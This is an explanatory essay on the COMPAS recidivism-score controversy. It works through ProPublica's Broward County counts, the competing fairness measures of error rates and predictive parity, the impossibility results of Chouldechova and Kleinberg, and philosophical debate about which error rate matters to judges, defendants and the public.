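# Unequal false positives and false negatives in recidivism prediction: who is advantaged, who is disadvantaged, and from whose point of view

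## What was the dispute over COMPAS about?

A recidivism score is an estimate of how likely a person is to commit another offence. Its makers look at past offenders, find which facts about them, such as age and number of earlier arrests, were associated with later arrests, and turn those facts into a formula. Courts and prison services then apply the formula to new cases. Judges in parts of the United States see these scores when deciding whom to release before trial and on what bond, and in some states also at sentencing. Probation and parole officers use them to decide how closely to supervise someone.

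COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial score of this kind made by Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. Its questionnaire has 137 items, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records, and race is not among them. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the great majority of the items measure needs, such as drug treatment, and are not used in the risk score. The scale for violent reoffending has only five inputs, including current age, age at first arrest and history of violence (Severson, 2026, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*). The company keeps the weight of each input secret.

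A COMPAS score is a whole number from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The score shows how a person ranks against a reference population, so a 7 does not mean a 70 percent chance of a new offence. Jurisdictions can move the cut-offs, which are the points on the scale where the label or the decision changes.

Courts use the label in different ways. Broward County, Florida, adopted COMPAS in 2008 to relieve a crowded jail by identifying defendants who were safe to release before trial, but did not use the score in sentencing. Wisconsin did, and in one case there a score changed the sentence. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) describes how a prosecutor and a defence lawyer agreed on a year in county jail for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The judge saw that Zilly had a high score for violent reoffending,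 rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. After an appeal, the judge cut this to 18 months and said that this would probably have been the original sentence without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections, in a fact sheet that became public in 2016, advised that COMPAS should not be the sole or deciding factor in a sentence.

### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom in New York, produced *Machine Bias*. The accompanying method paper, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describes how its reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, since the county mainly used the score at that stage, and looked up each person's later record. For the analysis of errors, they dropped everyone with less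 than two years of follow-up, which left 7,214 people.

In these data, "reoffend" means that police arrested the person for a new offence within two years of the score. Traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances and arrests for missing a court date did not count. Nobody knows how many people offended without being arrested, or how many of those arrested had done nothing, so the true rate of offending is unknown. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75 percent of 400 randomly checked cases.

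The reporters also merged the medium and high labels, so anyone with a score of 5 or more counts as higher-risk in this analysis. ProPublica did this because, according to Northpointe's own guide for practitioners, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. Each person then falls into one of four boxes.

| Black defendants | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
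|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| Total | 1,522 | 2,174 | 3,696 |

| White defendants | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| Reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |
| Total | 1,600 | 854 | 2,454 |

The other 1,064 people belonged to neither group, and the dispute passed them by.

### The terms of the argument

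A false positive is a person with the higher-risk label who does not reoffend. *Machine Bias* opens with one, Brisha Borden, who is Black. At 18 she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter from a street near Fort Lauderdale and dropped them when the child's mother came running. Borden had only juvenile misdemeanours on her record, but her risk score was high. Two years later she had no new charges. A false negative is a person with the low-risk label who does reoffend. Vernon Prater, who is white, had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery when police picked him up for shoplifting. His score was low, but he later broke into a warehouse and stole electronics worth thousands of dollars.

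There were 805 false positives among Black defendants and 349 among white defendants. These counts mean little without a denominator, and the dispute was over which one to use.

| Measure | What it divides | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | False positives, by everyone who did not reoffend | 805 / 1,795 = 44.9% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False-negative rate | False negatives, by everyone who did reoffend | 532 / 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 / 966 = 47.7% |
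| Positive predictive value | Reoffenders with the higher-risk label, by everyone with that label | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 / 854 = 59.1% |
| Base rate | Everyone who reoffended, by the whole group | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 / 2,454 = 39.4% |
| Error ratio | False positives, by false negatives | 805 / 532 = 1.5 | 349 / 461 = 0.8 |

Each of the two error rates is a share of a row in the earlier tables, the proportion of people with a given outcome who had the wrong label. Positive predictive value is a share of a column, the proportion of people with the higher-risk label who were later arrested. The 805 Black defendants who had the higher-risk label but stayed free of arrest enter both calculations, first as a share of the 1,795 who stayed free of arrest and then as part of the 2,174 who had the higher-risk label.

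Three standards of fairness build on these measures. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate, and COMPAS in Broward clearly fails it. Predictive parity requires the same positive predictive value in both groups. COMPAS comes fairly close, and the small gap is in the opposite direction from the gaps in error rates: 63 percent of Black defendants with the higher-risk label reoffended, compared with 59 percent of white defendants with that label. Calibration applies a similar test at every score instead of to one merged label, requiring people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. A stricter form also requires that rate to match the predicted probability, which makes sense for a tool that reports probabilities but not for one that only ranks people from 1 to 10.

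The last term, the cost ratio, is a judgement and cannot be calculated from any table. It is how many times worse someone considers one kind of error than the other. A person who thinks releasing one person who reoffends is as bad as detaining three people needlessly has a cost ratio of three to one. The cost ratio is easy to confuse with the error ratio, which compares how many errors of each kind a tool made.

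### The exchange of 2016

ProPublica published *Machine Bias* on 23 May 2016, with a subheading that described the software as "biased against blacks". Angwin and colleagues reported that COMPAS made errors about equally often for Black and white defendants, but in different directions. Their tables show that it misclassified 36 percent of Black defendants and 33 percent of white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were labelled higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were labelled low-risk far more often than Black defendants.

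ProPublica also ran a regression that held age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending constant, and found that Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. On the separate scale for violent offences, it found false-positive rates of 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants, and false-negative rates of 38 percent for Black defendants and 63 percent for white defendants. That scale was a weak predictor overall, since only one in five of the defendants it marked as higher risk were later arrested for a violent crime.

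Northpointe had already rejected the findings in a letter that the article quoted. In July it published a 37-page report, *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*, based on the same data. The company's announcement, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, attributed the finding of racial bias to statistical and technical errors, including badly specified regressions and a misuse of the error rates. Northpointe concluded that the score was equally predictive for Black and white defendants and therefore unbiased. It did not deny that the error rates differed, but held that an unbiased score produces such a difference when two groups have different distributions of scores.

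ProPublica stood by its conclusions in two pieces published the same month, one for general readers and one on method. It granted that more Black defendants would be expected in the higher-risk category because they were rearrested at a higher rate, but called this "true, but not the whole story". On the merged labels, ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* noted that the gap had grown when the reporters counted only scores of 8 to 10 as risky. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be labeled risky.

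Both of ProPublica's replies contain a slip that comes from mixing up denominators. The reply for general readers said that 45 percent of Black defendants in the higher-risk group were misclassified, against 23 percent of white defendants. Those figures are false-positive rates, which measure the share of people who did not reoffend who were labeled higher-risk. Among defendants labeled higher-risk, 37 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants did not reoffend. The technical reply said that a white defendant with a higher-risk score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but ProPublica's own table shows the opposite (59 percent against 63 percent). ProPublica based this claim on likelihood ratios, which measure how far a label shifts the odds of reoffending from a group's starting odds but don't account for the difference between the groups' starting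 odds. Neither slip affects the original tables.

In September three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, defended the company's position in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in the journal *Federal Probation*. They were not writing on the company's behalf, and said they endorsed neither COMPAS nor the use of risk scores at sentencing. An earlier version was probably circulating by July, because in its reply that month ProPublica referred readers to its notes on an academic paper defending Northpointe's approach. Using ProPublica's data on the 5,278 Black and white defendants with complete case records, the researchers found no evidence of predictive bias by race. They concluded that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of rearrest for either group.

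Their figures come near to calibration, at least across the three labels:

| Label | White defendants rearrested | Black defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

Flores and colleagues also objected to ProPublica's test design. They argued that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales on people under supervision after a conviction, while ProPublica had tested them on people awaiting trial. This is a fair point about the scales' purpose, but it does less to excuse their results in Broward, where the county was giving these scores to judges before trial. The researchers also complained that a tool with three risk levels makes no yes-or-no predictions, and that merging medium with high forces it to. Yet when they recounted the errors with ProPublica's cut-off, the results were similar, with false-positive rates of 42 percent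 for Black and 22 percent for white defendants and false-negative rates of 28 and 50 percent. Counting only the high label as a prediction of rearrest lowered the false-positive rates to 14 and 5 percent and raised the false-negative rates to 62 and 80 percent. At both cut-offs, Black defendants had the higher false-positive rate and white defendants had the higher false-negative rate.

By the autumn, both sides agreed on the basic counts but disagreed on how to test for bias. ProPublica looked at how COMPAS had scored defendants who did or did not go on to reoffend, while ProPublica's critics looked at how likely defendants with a given score were to reoffend, and each side took its own test to be the correct one.

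### Where COMPAS is in use now

COMPAS remained in use after the dispute. equivant offers it to agencies as one of several assessments on its *Risk Needs Assessments* page. In January 2026, Severson described it as one of the most widely adopted tools in corrections, used by hundreds of jurisdictions for pretrial, sentencing and prison management decisions. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections reported for the 2025 fiscal year that it assesses people with COMPAS from intake onward, and that the results affect which programmes they enter and how the department supervises them after release.

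Some of these uses differ greatly from the one ProPublica studied. The jail of Bernalillo County, New Mexico, gives the assessment only to people who are still in custody after the first booking stage, normally within 72 hours of admission, and uses it to choose between minimum, medium and maximum security. The relevant outcome is misconduct inside the jail. A false positive there is someone held in stricter housing than necessary, and the Broward error rates do not show how often that happens.

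It is less clear whether Broward itself still uses COMPAS. The Florida legislature's research office, OPPAGA, surveyed the state's 33 pretrial release programmes about their work in 2024, and 22 reported using a risk assessment tool. OPPAGA's *County Pretrial Release Programs* (2025) counts ten tools and names nine, none of which is COMPAS. Broward's programme was the largest surveyed, with 9,400 defendants, but the list does not match tools to counties. A judge or a jail can also use a score that the release programme does not.

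## Whose question does each error rate answer?

One can divide the 805 Black and 349 white false positives in the Broward data by the number of people in each group who did not reoffend, the number labeled higher-risk, or the group's total size. The divisor determines which group seems worse off.

### The same errors over three denominators

The table below gives all three results, calculated from ProPublica's published counts. It also gives them for the 532 Black and 461 white false negatives.

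| Error | As a share of | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | Everyone who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False positives | Everyone with the higher-risk label | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| False positives | The whole group | 21.8% | 14.2% |
| False negatives | Everyone who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| False negatives | Everyone with the low-risk label | 35.0% | 28.8% |
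| False negatives | The whole group | 14.4% | 18.8% |

Among people who did not reoffend, ProPublica found that Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been labelled higher-risk. Among people labelled higher-risk, the label was wrong slightly more often for white defendants. The direction changes because the two rates divide the same false positives by different totals. The 349 white false positives are 23% of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend, but 41% of the 854 who were labelled higher-risk. The 805 Black false positives are 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, but 37% of the 2,174 who were labelled higher-risk.

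Dividing the number of false positives by the size of the whole group gives a result in between. Black defendants still fare worse, but by a factor of 1.5 rather than the 1.9 for false-positive rates. The gap is smaller because only people who do not reoffend can become false positives, and they made up 49 percent of the Black defendants and 61 percent of the white defendants.

The pattern reverses for false negatives, with white defendants who reoffended much more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have been labeled low risk. But the low-risk label was less reliable for Black defendants. Of those given that label, 35 percent of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 29 percent of white defendants.

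*Algorithmic Fairness*, a teaching notebook from Elements of Data Science, recomputes these figures from ProPublica's data and reaches opposite conclusions depending on the measure. COMPAS looks biased against Black defendants when judged by error rates, but biased in their favour when judged by how often each label proved right. This is because Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants with the same label, whether low or higher risk.

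*Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, a 2020 statistics paper, warns that sampling error will make measured rates differ a little between groups even if the true rates are identical. The gap of just under four points among people with the higher-risk label is about as large as chance could produce in samples of this size, but the gap of 21 points among people who did not reoffend is far too large to be due to chance.

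### The judge's figure and the defendant's figure

Northpointe argued that the errors ProPublica had counted were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency", because a judge or probation officer looking at a score does not know whether the person will reoffend. Suppose a Black defendant in Broward has the higher-risk label. The judge can use the fact that 63 percent of Black defendants with this label reoffended. To use the false-positive rate of 45 percent, the judge would need to know already that this defendant was not going to reoffend, and would then not need COMPAS.

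Northpointe used "model errors" to mean the false-positive and false-negative rates, which group people by what they later did. It used "target population errors" to mean the share of people with a given label for whom the label proved wrong, which is one minus the predictive value. In Broward, these errors were 37 and 41 percent for the higher-risk label, and 35 and 29 percent for the low-risk label. Northpointe accused ProPublica of passing off model errors as target population errors. ProPublica denied this in its technical reply, saying that Northpointe was describing predictive values while ProPublica had reported true and false positive rates.

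*Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport* (2021) points out that in real forecasting the outcome is unknown, and later decisions rest mainly on the forecast. It also notes that false positives and false negatives have nevertheless been central to what statisticians and computer scientists write about fairness.

Northpointe's argument is a good one for a single case, but it is weaker when a county reviews its use of the tool after some years. By then the county knows who reoffended, so it can calculate the false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but had been labelled high risk. That rate doesn't help a judge on the day of the hearing, but it might well help an official decide whether to keep COMPAS or where to set the cut-off.

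In its reply for general readers, ProPublica described the customers for COMPAS as mainly judges and granted that the company could call the tool informative and unbiased from their point of view. ProPublica was concerned instead with the defendants, "particularly those wrongly classified as future criminals". Andrew Gelman, a professor of statistics and political science at Columbia University, told ProPublica that a correctly calibrated system "might be unbiased" from the sentencer's perspective but "could be biased" from a criminal defendant's.

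Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, extended this into a general way of reading the table in a conference tutorial two years later. In the abstract, Narayanan (2018), in *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*, described mathematical definitions of fairness as "laden with values and politics", and said that he wanted to make the values in each of them explicit. According to *TL;DS*, a set of notes on the tutorial, he assigned a different measure to each of three stakeholders:

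- A decision-maker wants to know how many of the people labelled positive will reoffend, which is the positive predictive value.
- A defendant looks at the false-positive rate.
- Society asks whether the selected set is demographically balanced. In Broward, 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants had the higher-risk label.

The notes add that there is no "right" direction for reading the table. Narayanan's scheme is a useful reminder that everyone reads these figures from some point of view, but it is a sketch, and the entry for society is the roughest part. That entry is demographic balance, which ignores whether the labels were right. A member of the public who worries about new crimes would care more about false negatives, which were 14 percent of all Black defendants and 19 percent of all white defendants. Another who worries about people being jailed for no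 purpose would look at false positives, which were 22 percent of all Black defendants and 14 percent of all white defendants.

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, Patty and Penn (2022) compare research on algorithmic fairness, by computer scientists and others, with an older economic literature on statistical discrimination, or why employers treat groups differently. In their view, the main difference is whose welfare comes first. Researchers who study algorithmic fairness tend to ask how a cut-off affects the applicants, while those who study statistical discrimination tend to ask how it affects the employer.

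### What a defendant can know beforehand

The contrast between judge and defendant is less clear than Gelman's remark suggests, because a defendant's position changes as more information comes in. Before the assessment, a defendant who knows only their race has only the whole-group figures to go by: a 22 percent chance of becoming a false positive for Black defendants and 14 percent for white defendants. Once labeled higher risk, a Black defendant has a 37 percent chance of not reoffending and a white defendant 41 percent, the same figures the judge has. Only a person who has gone two years without an arrest belongs to the pool in which 45 percent of Black and 23 percent of white defendants had been wrongly labeled higher risk.

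So a defendant and a judge looking at a new score have much the same information, and the same rate is relevant to both. The false-positive rate becomes available later, to anyone looking back once the outcomes are known. Much of the disagreement that Gelman described as one between parties is also about whether to judge before or after the outcome is known.

Robert Long, a philosopher then at New York University, argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) against complaints that rest on the false-positive rate. His argument is based on the fact that calibration and the false-positive rate start from the same count of errors but divide it by different totals. Long imagines a Black defendant who was detained and never rearrested. The defendant points out that, among people who were never rearrested, a greater share of Black defendants than of white defendants were detained, and concludes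 that he unfairly faced a greater risk of this error.

Long tests the complaint on a less charged case. A teacher marks papers from two sections of a course, and every paper deserves either an A or a B. In both sections, one in five of the papers given a B deserved an A.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs the teacher gives | 10 | 20 |
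| Wrong Bs | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong Bs as a share of all Bs | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong Bs as a share of papers that deserve an A | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, is one of the four who deserved an A and got a B. He protests that being in Section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert's risk was 20 percent and would have been the same in Section 1, since the teacher marks both sections the same way. Long thinks the same is true of defendants. If 80 percent of people with a certain score are rearrested, anyone with that score has a 20 percent risk of being detained in error, whatever the false-positive rate in their group.

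The 20 percent figure is right for someone who knows that a paper got a B but not what it deserved. A student who knew before grading only her section and that her paper deserved an A would have reason to put her chance of a B at 40 percent in one section and 10 percent in the other. Long can answer that moving the paper to the other section would not have changed its grade, because the teacher looks only at the paper. But to use his section's rate in advance, Filbert would need to know what his paper deserved. A student may have a fair idea of that, but a defendant cannot know that the police will not arrest him in the next two years, even if he resolves to stay out of trouble.

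Long concedes that people in Filbert's position can complain that an error was made, but rejects the further claim that the false-positive rate proves they ran a higher risk because of their group. Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough to show that unequal rates are not unfair.

Long also has an explanation for why equal false-positive rates seem so obviously fair. A caving trip, for example, might be unsafe for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to go, but there are only 120 places, so 30 of these 150 people must stay behind. A fair lottery gives each of them the same chance of missing out, whether they are men or women. The share of suitable people who miss out, which the organisers equalise between men and women, has the same form as a false-positive rate. But the organisers know who is suitable, whereas nobody in Broward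 could have drawn lots among the defendants who would not reoffend, because nobody knew who they were.

People might still use error rates beforehand to decide how to behave. Patty and Penn explain that in theories of statistical discrimination, employers often look for a quality that applicants invest in, such as a skill. An applicant then has reason to care how much more often people with the skill pass the employer's test than people without it. The equivalent for COMPAS would be the difference between how often people who reoffend and people who do not are labeled higher-risk. In Broward that difference was 27 percentage points for Black defendants (72 percent against 45) and 29 points for white defendants (52 against 23), so the two groups were almost level on this measure.

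The comparison with hiring is limited, though, because a job applicant acquires the skill before taking the test, while nothing a defendant does in the two years after his COMPAS assessment can change that score. Staying out of trouble can help him only in a later assessment, through his record.

### Is a forecast wrong when the person does not reoffend?

A more basic doubt about the false-positive rate is whether a false positive is an error at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Algorithmic Fairness* contrasts forecasting with tasks like face recognition. When a phone uses face recognition to unlock, there is a fact about who is holding it, and the software gets it right or wrong. A forecast is harder to assess. If a score means that 70 percent of the people who have it will reoffend, and 7 out of 10 do, the score may be accurate even though a particular person with that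 score does not reoffend.

The Broward data offer a similar example. Of the defendants who scored seven, 60 percent of white and 61 percent of Black defendants reoffended, according to Washington Post figures reproduced in Elements of Data Science. About 4 in 10 defendants with that score were expected not to reoffend, so the fact that a particular defendant did not reoffend doesn't suggest that his score was wrong. He counts as a false positive only because ProPublica turned a ranking into a yes-or-no prediction by drawing a line at five, which Flores and colleagues also criticized.

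Judges, however, must make yes-or-no decisions. Long, who is critical of the false-positive rate, agrees that the harm to people comes mainly from decisions, and also applies the term to them. A false-positive decision is one to detain somebody who would not have been rearrested. Even when a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rearrest is sound, detention based on it can be needless for 3 people in 10.

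ProPublica's side has a reply to the objection that nobody can know the future. Suppose a judge detains 100 people who each have a 70 percent chance of reoffending. The judge can't tell which of them would not have reoffended, but can be confident that there are about 30. Those people lose their liberty whether or not anyone can identify them. Ignorance may excuse the judge in each individual case, but it is a much weaker reason for a county to leave those 30 people out when it evaluates the tool, or to ignore which group they come from. Of the 1,154 Black and white defendants in Broward who were labeled higher risk and did not reoffend, 70 percent were Black, although Black defendants made up 60 percent of the two groups together.

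People reason this way about criminal trials. Courts do not know which of the people they convict are innocent, but the rate at which they convict innocent people matters a great deal to anyone assessing the system. Danielle Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, raised the same concern when she told ProPublica that "the whole point of due process is accuracy".

The parallel with trials is imperfect. When a court convicts an innocent defendant, it misses a fact that was already true and could have been discovered. On the day of a COMPAS assessment, there may be no discoverable difference between a person who will reoffend and one who will not. Later events, including the judge's own decision, help determine whether someone reoffends. Long mentions this complication but sets it aside for simplicity. The judge's decision also limits what we can learn in hindsight, because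 a person in jail has little opportunity to show what he would have done outside.

The reply is therefore strongest as a claim about harm. Some people lose their liberty needlessly, and a tool's record can be used to estimate roughly how many. But a further argument about what the two groups are owed is needed to show that Black defendants who do not reoffend are treated unfairly compared with white defendants who do not.

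### How the denominators get mixed up

The different error rates are easy to confuse, partly because they sound alike in ordinary English. Long notes that "equal rates of people inaccurately predicted as high risk" can seem to describe both calibration and equal false-positive rates. The 2020 statistics paper on conformal prediction sets includes an explicit warning not to confuse the two kinds of parity, but even writers who know the subject well have done so.

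ProPublica's reply for general readers is the best example. It gave 45 percent as a share of Black "higher risk defendants" and described 1,488 white defendants as "categorized as higher risk". But 1,488 is the number of white defendants who did not reoffend, and only 349 of them had the higher-risk label. Near the top, the reply also stated that Black defendants were twice as likely to be rated higher risk and not reoffend. Read literally, this compares all Black defendants with all white defendants, and the figures are 22 percent and 14 percent, a ratio of about one and a half. The reply also stated that white defendants were twice as likely to face new charges after getting a low-risk label, but among people with that label, Black defendants reoffended more often. Both statements come close to the truth only if one first separates the people who reoffended from those who did not.

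The reply then described 40 percent of predictions as incorrect. That is roughly the share of higher-risk labels that were wrong, 1,282 out of 3,317 in the full sample. Counting both labels, COMPAS misclassified 35 percent of the 7,214 people. Citron then criticised "a 40% inaccurate result, that is skewed against a subordinated group", which combines findings about two different groups of people. The skew against Black defendants appears among people who did not reoffend. The 40 percent refers to people labelled higher risk, and in that group the label was wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

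Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy misdefines the false-positive rate. It correctly describes ProPublica's finding as one about people who did not go on to reoffend, but a few paragraphs later it defines the rate as the share of people predicted to have a trait who don't have it. By that definition, the Broward rates would be 37 percent for Black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants, so ProPublica could not have reported a higher rate for Black defendants. Equal false-positive rates would also be the same as predictive parity, so the two could never conflict.

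The entry also blurs the distinction between being likely to reoffend and actually reoffending when it discusses the principle of treating like cases alike. It links equalized odds to the idea that people who are equally likely to reoffend should get the same score, but equalized odds compares people who did reoffend with each other, and people who did not with each other. Two defendants who each had a 60 percent chance of reoffending can easily end up in different groups.

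Even Long's preprint, which is largely about denominators, once describes a false negative as a "high risk" defendant who was not rearrested, which is a false positive. The table that follows labels both errors correctly, and the mistake doesn't affect Long's argument, which concerns false positives.

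## Why do the error rates differ between the groups?

If we accept the Broward counts, the arithmetic supports Northpointe's claim that even an unbiased score can produce unequal error rates. But some of those counts are doubtful, because they record arrests instead of offences, leave out people who spent much of the period in jail, and include almost a thousand people whom ProPublica should have dropped.

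### The equation that ties the rates together

Suppose 60 of every 100 people with the higher-risk label reoffend. Then there are 40 false positives for every 60 correct labels. In general, the number of false positives is the number of correct labels times (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. The number of correct labels is in turn the number of people who reoffend times (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false-negative rate. To turn the count of false positives into a rate, one divides it by the number of people who did not reoffend. If p is the base rate, there are p/(1 − p) people who reoffend for each person who does not, so the false-positive rate, FPR, is:

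FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain the COMPAS dispute. It assumes nothing about where the labels come from, so it would hold just as well for a judge's hunches. ProPublica's counts fit it in both groups:

| Term | Black defendants | White defendants | Black ÷ white |
|---|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1,901 / 1,795 = 1.059 | 966 / 1,488 = 0.649 | 1.63 |
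| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 805 / 1,369 = 0.588 | 349 / 505 = 0.691 | 0.85 |
| 1 − FNR | 1,369 / 1,901 = 0.720 | 505 / 966 = 0.523 | 1.38 |
| Product: false-positive rate | 0.45 | 0.23 | 1.91 |

The difference in base rates contributes most to the gap. If both groups had the whole sample's predictive value (61 percent) and false-negative rate (37 percent), the false-positive rate would still be 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. When base rates differ and predictive values are equal, at least one of the two error rates must also differ.

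A county can choose which measures to equalise, but others will then differ between the groups. Chouldechova calculated that for Black defendants to have the same predictive value and false-positive rate as white defendants, their false-negative rate would have to rise from 28 percent to around 70 percent. Most of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend would then be labelled low-risk. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the predictive values differ. The notebook from Elements of Data Science calculates that both error rates in Broward would be close to equal if white defendants were labelled higher-risk from a score of roughly 4 and Black defendants from roughly 6. The higher-risk label would then be correct for 55 percent of the white defendants who had it and 66 percent of the Black defendants.

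### Two groups and one accurate score

In an invented example, two groups have 100 people each, and a score correctly estimates each person's risk as either 70 percent or 30 percent. Everyone above 50 percent gets the higher-risk label. Group A has 50 people at each level, while group B has 20 people at 70 percent and 80 at 30 percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk label (70% risk) | 35 reoffend, 15 do not | 14 reoffend, 6 do not |
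| Low-risk label (30% risk) | 15 reoffend, 35 do not | 24 reoffend, 56 do not |
| Base rate | 50% | 38% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 15 / 50 = 30% | 6 / 62 = 9.7% |
| False-negative rate | 15 / 50 = 30% | 24 / 38 = 63% |

The score is calibrated even in the strict sense, and it does not use group membership. Yet among people who do not reoffend, those in group A are three times as likely as those in group B to have been labeled higher-risk. This is because more of group A had a 70 percent risk of reoffending, and 3 in 10 people at that risk do not reoffend. Like the Black defendants in Broward, group A has the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate.

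Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a better score could not avoid the conflict. They set three conditions. The score must be calibrated in the strict sense within each group, people who do not reoffend must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do reoffend. The last two conditions resemble equalized odds but need no cut-off. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

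Let x be the average score of the people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. If a score is calibrated in the strict sense, its average over the whole group equals the base rate p, so p = (1 − p)x + py. Rearranging gives x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must therefore be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where everyone who will not reoffend scores zero and everyone who will scores 100 percent. Then x = 0 and y = 1, so the left side becomes zero divided by zero and no longer restricts the base rates.

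In the invented example, the average score among people who do not reoffend is 42 percent in group A and 34 percent in group B. Among those who do reoffend, the averages are 58 and 45 percent. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem: a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. They took no position on which condition to give up, and noted that human decision-makers face the same limits. Because COMPAS only ranks people, Chouldechova's identity applies to the Broward labels more directly than their theorem does.

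### The spread of risk and the cut-off

Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all the conditions at once, but they do not guarantee it. For example, a group C with 50 people at 90 percent risk and 50 at 10 percent has the same 50 percent base rate as group A, but both of its error rates are 10 percent instead of 30. Its error rates are lower because fewer of its members have a risk near 50 percent, where a yes-or-no label is most often wrong.

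A group's false-positive rate can change when nothing changes for the people already in it. If 100 more people at 30 percent risk joined group A, about 70 of them would not reoffend, and none would be labelled higher-risk. Group A would still have 15 false positives, but among 120 people who do not reoffend instead of 50, so the rate would fall from 30 to 12.5 percent. Police who start booking more people for petty offences could therefore lower a group's false-positive rate without changing anyone's score.

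The cut-off matters just as much. If everyone were labelled higher-risk, both groups would have a false-positive rate of 100 percent, and if nobody were, both rates would be zero, so a gap can arise only at cut-offs between these extremes. For all Broward defendants together, a cut-off of 2 would give a false-positive rate of 71 percent and a false-negative rate of about 10 percent, compared with 32 and 37 percent at ProPublica's cut-off of 5. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as higher-risk, the false-positive rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. The ratio between them grew, but the difference shrank from 21 percentage points to 11, so whether the higher cut-off made the disparity worse depends on which measure one uses. Chouldechova checked the whole range of cut-offs and found both error rates unequal throughout.

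The error rates differ largely because white defendants cluster at the low COMPAS scores, while Black defendants are spread almost evenly from 1 to 10. The gap does not arise because the tool is much worse at ranking Black defendants, since it ranks people about equally well within each group. According to Elements of Data Science, a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not about 70 percent of the time among white defendants and 69 percent among Black defendants, with ties counted as half.

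Age and criminal record account for some of that difference. Among people who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. Age alone can produce such a gap, because younger people are rearrested more often and age is correlated with race in the Broward data. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) report in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that a simple model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

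### ProPublica's answer to the base-rate objection

Northpointe accused ProPublica of neglecting the groups' different base rates of reoffending. ProPublica replied that its logistic regression had accounted for the difference by holding later reoffending constant, and had still found the 45 percent gap. Logistic regression estimates how several factors together change the odds of an outcome, here a medium or high score.

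The published coefficients reproduce that figure for one kind of person, a man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences and a felony charge who did not reoffend. In the model, such a man has an 18 percent chance of a medium or high score if he is white and a 26 percent chance if he is Black. The relative difference is smaller for people whose record already makes a higher score likely.

This is evidence that the few factors in ProPublica's model do not explain the whole difference in scores, but it is much weaker evidence that COMPAS overstates Black defendants' risk. Holding later reoffending constant does not remove the effect of the base rate. Among the people in groups A and B who did not reoffend, members of group A had the label three times as often, although the score was accurate for everyone. The regression would avoid this problem only if its other factors captured everything relevant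 to a person's risk.

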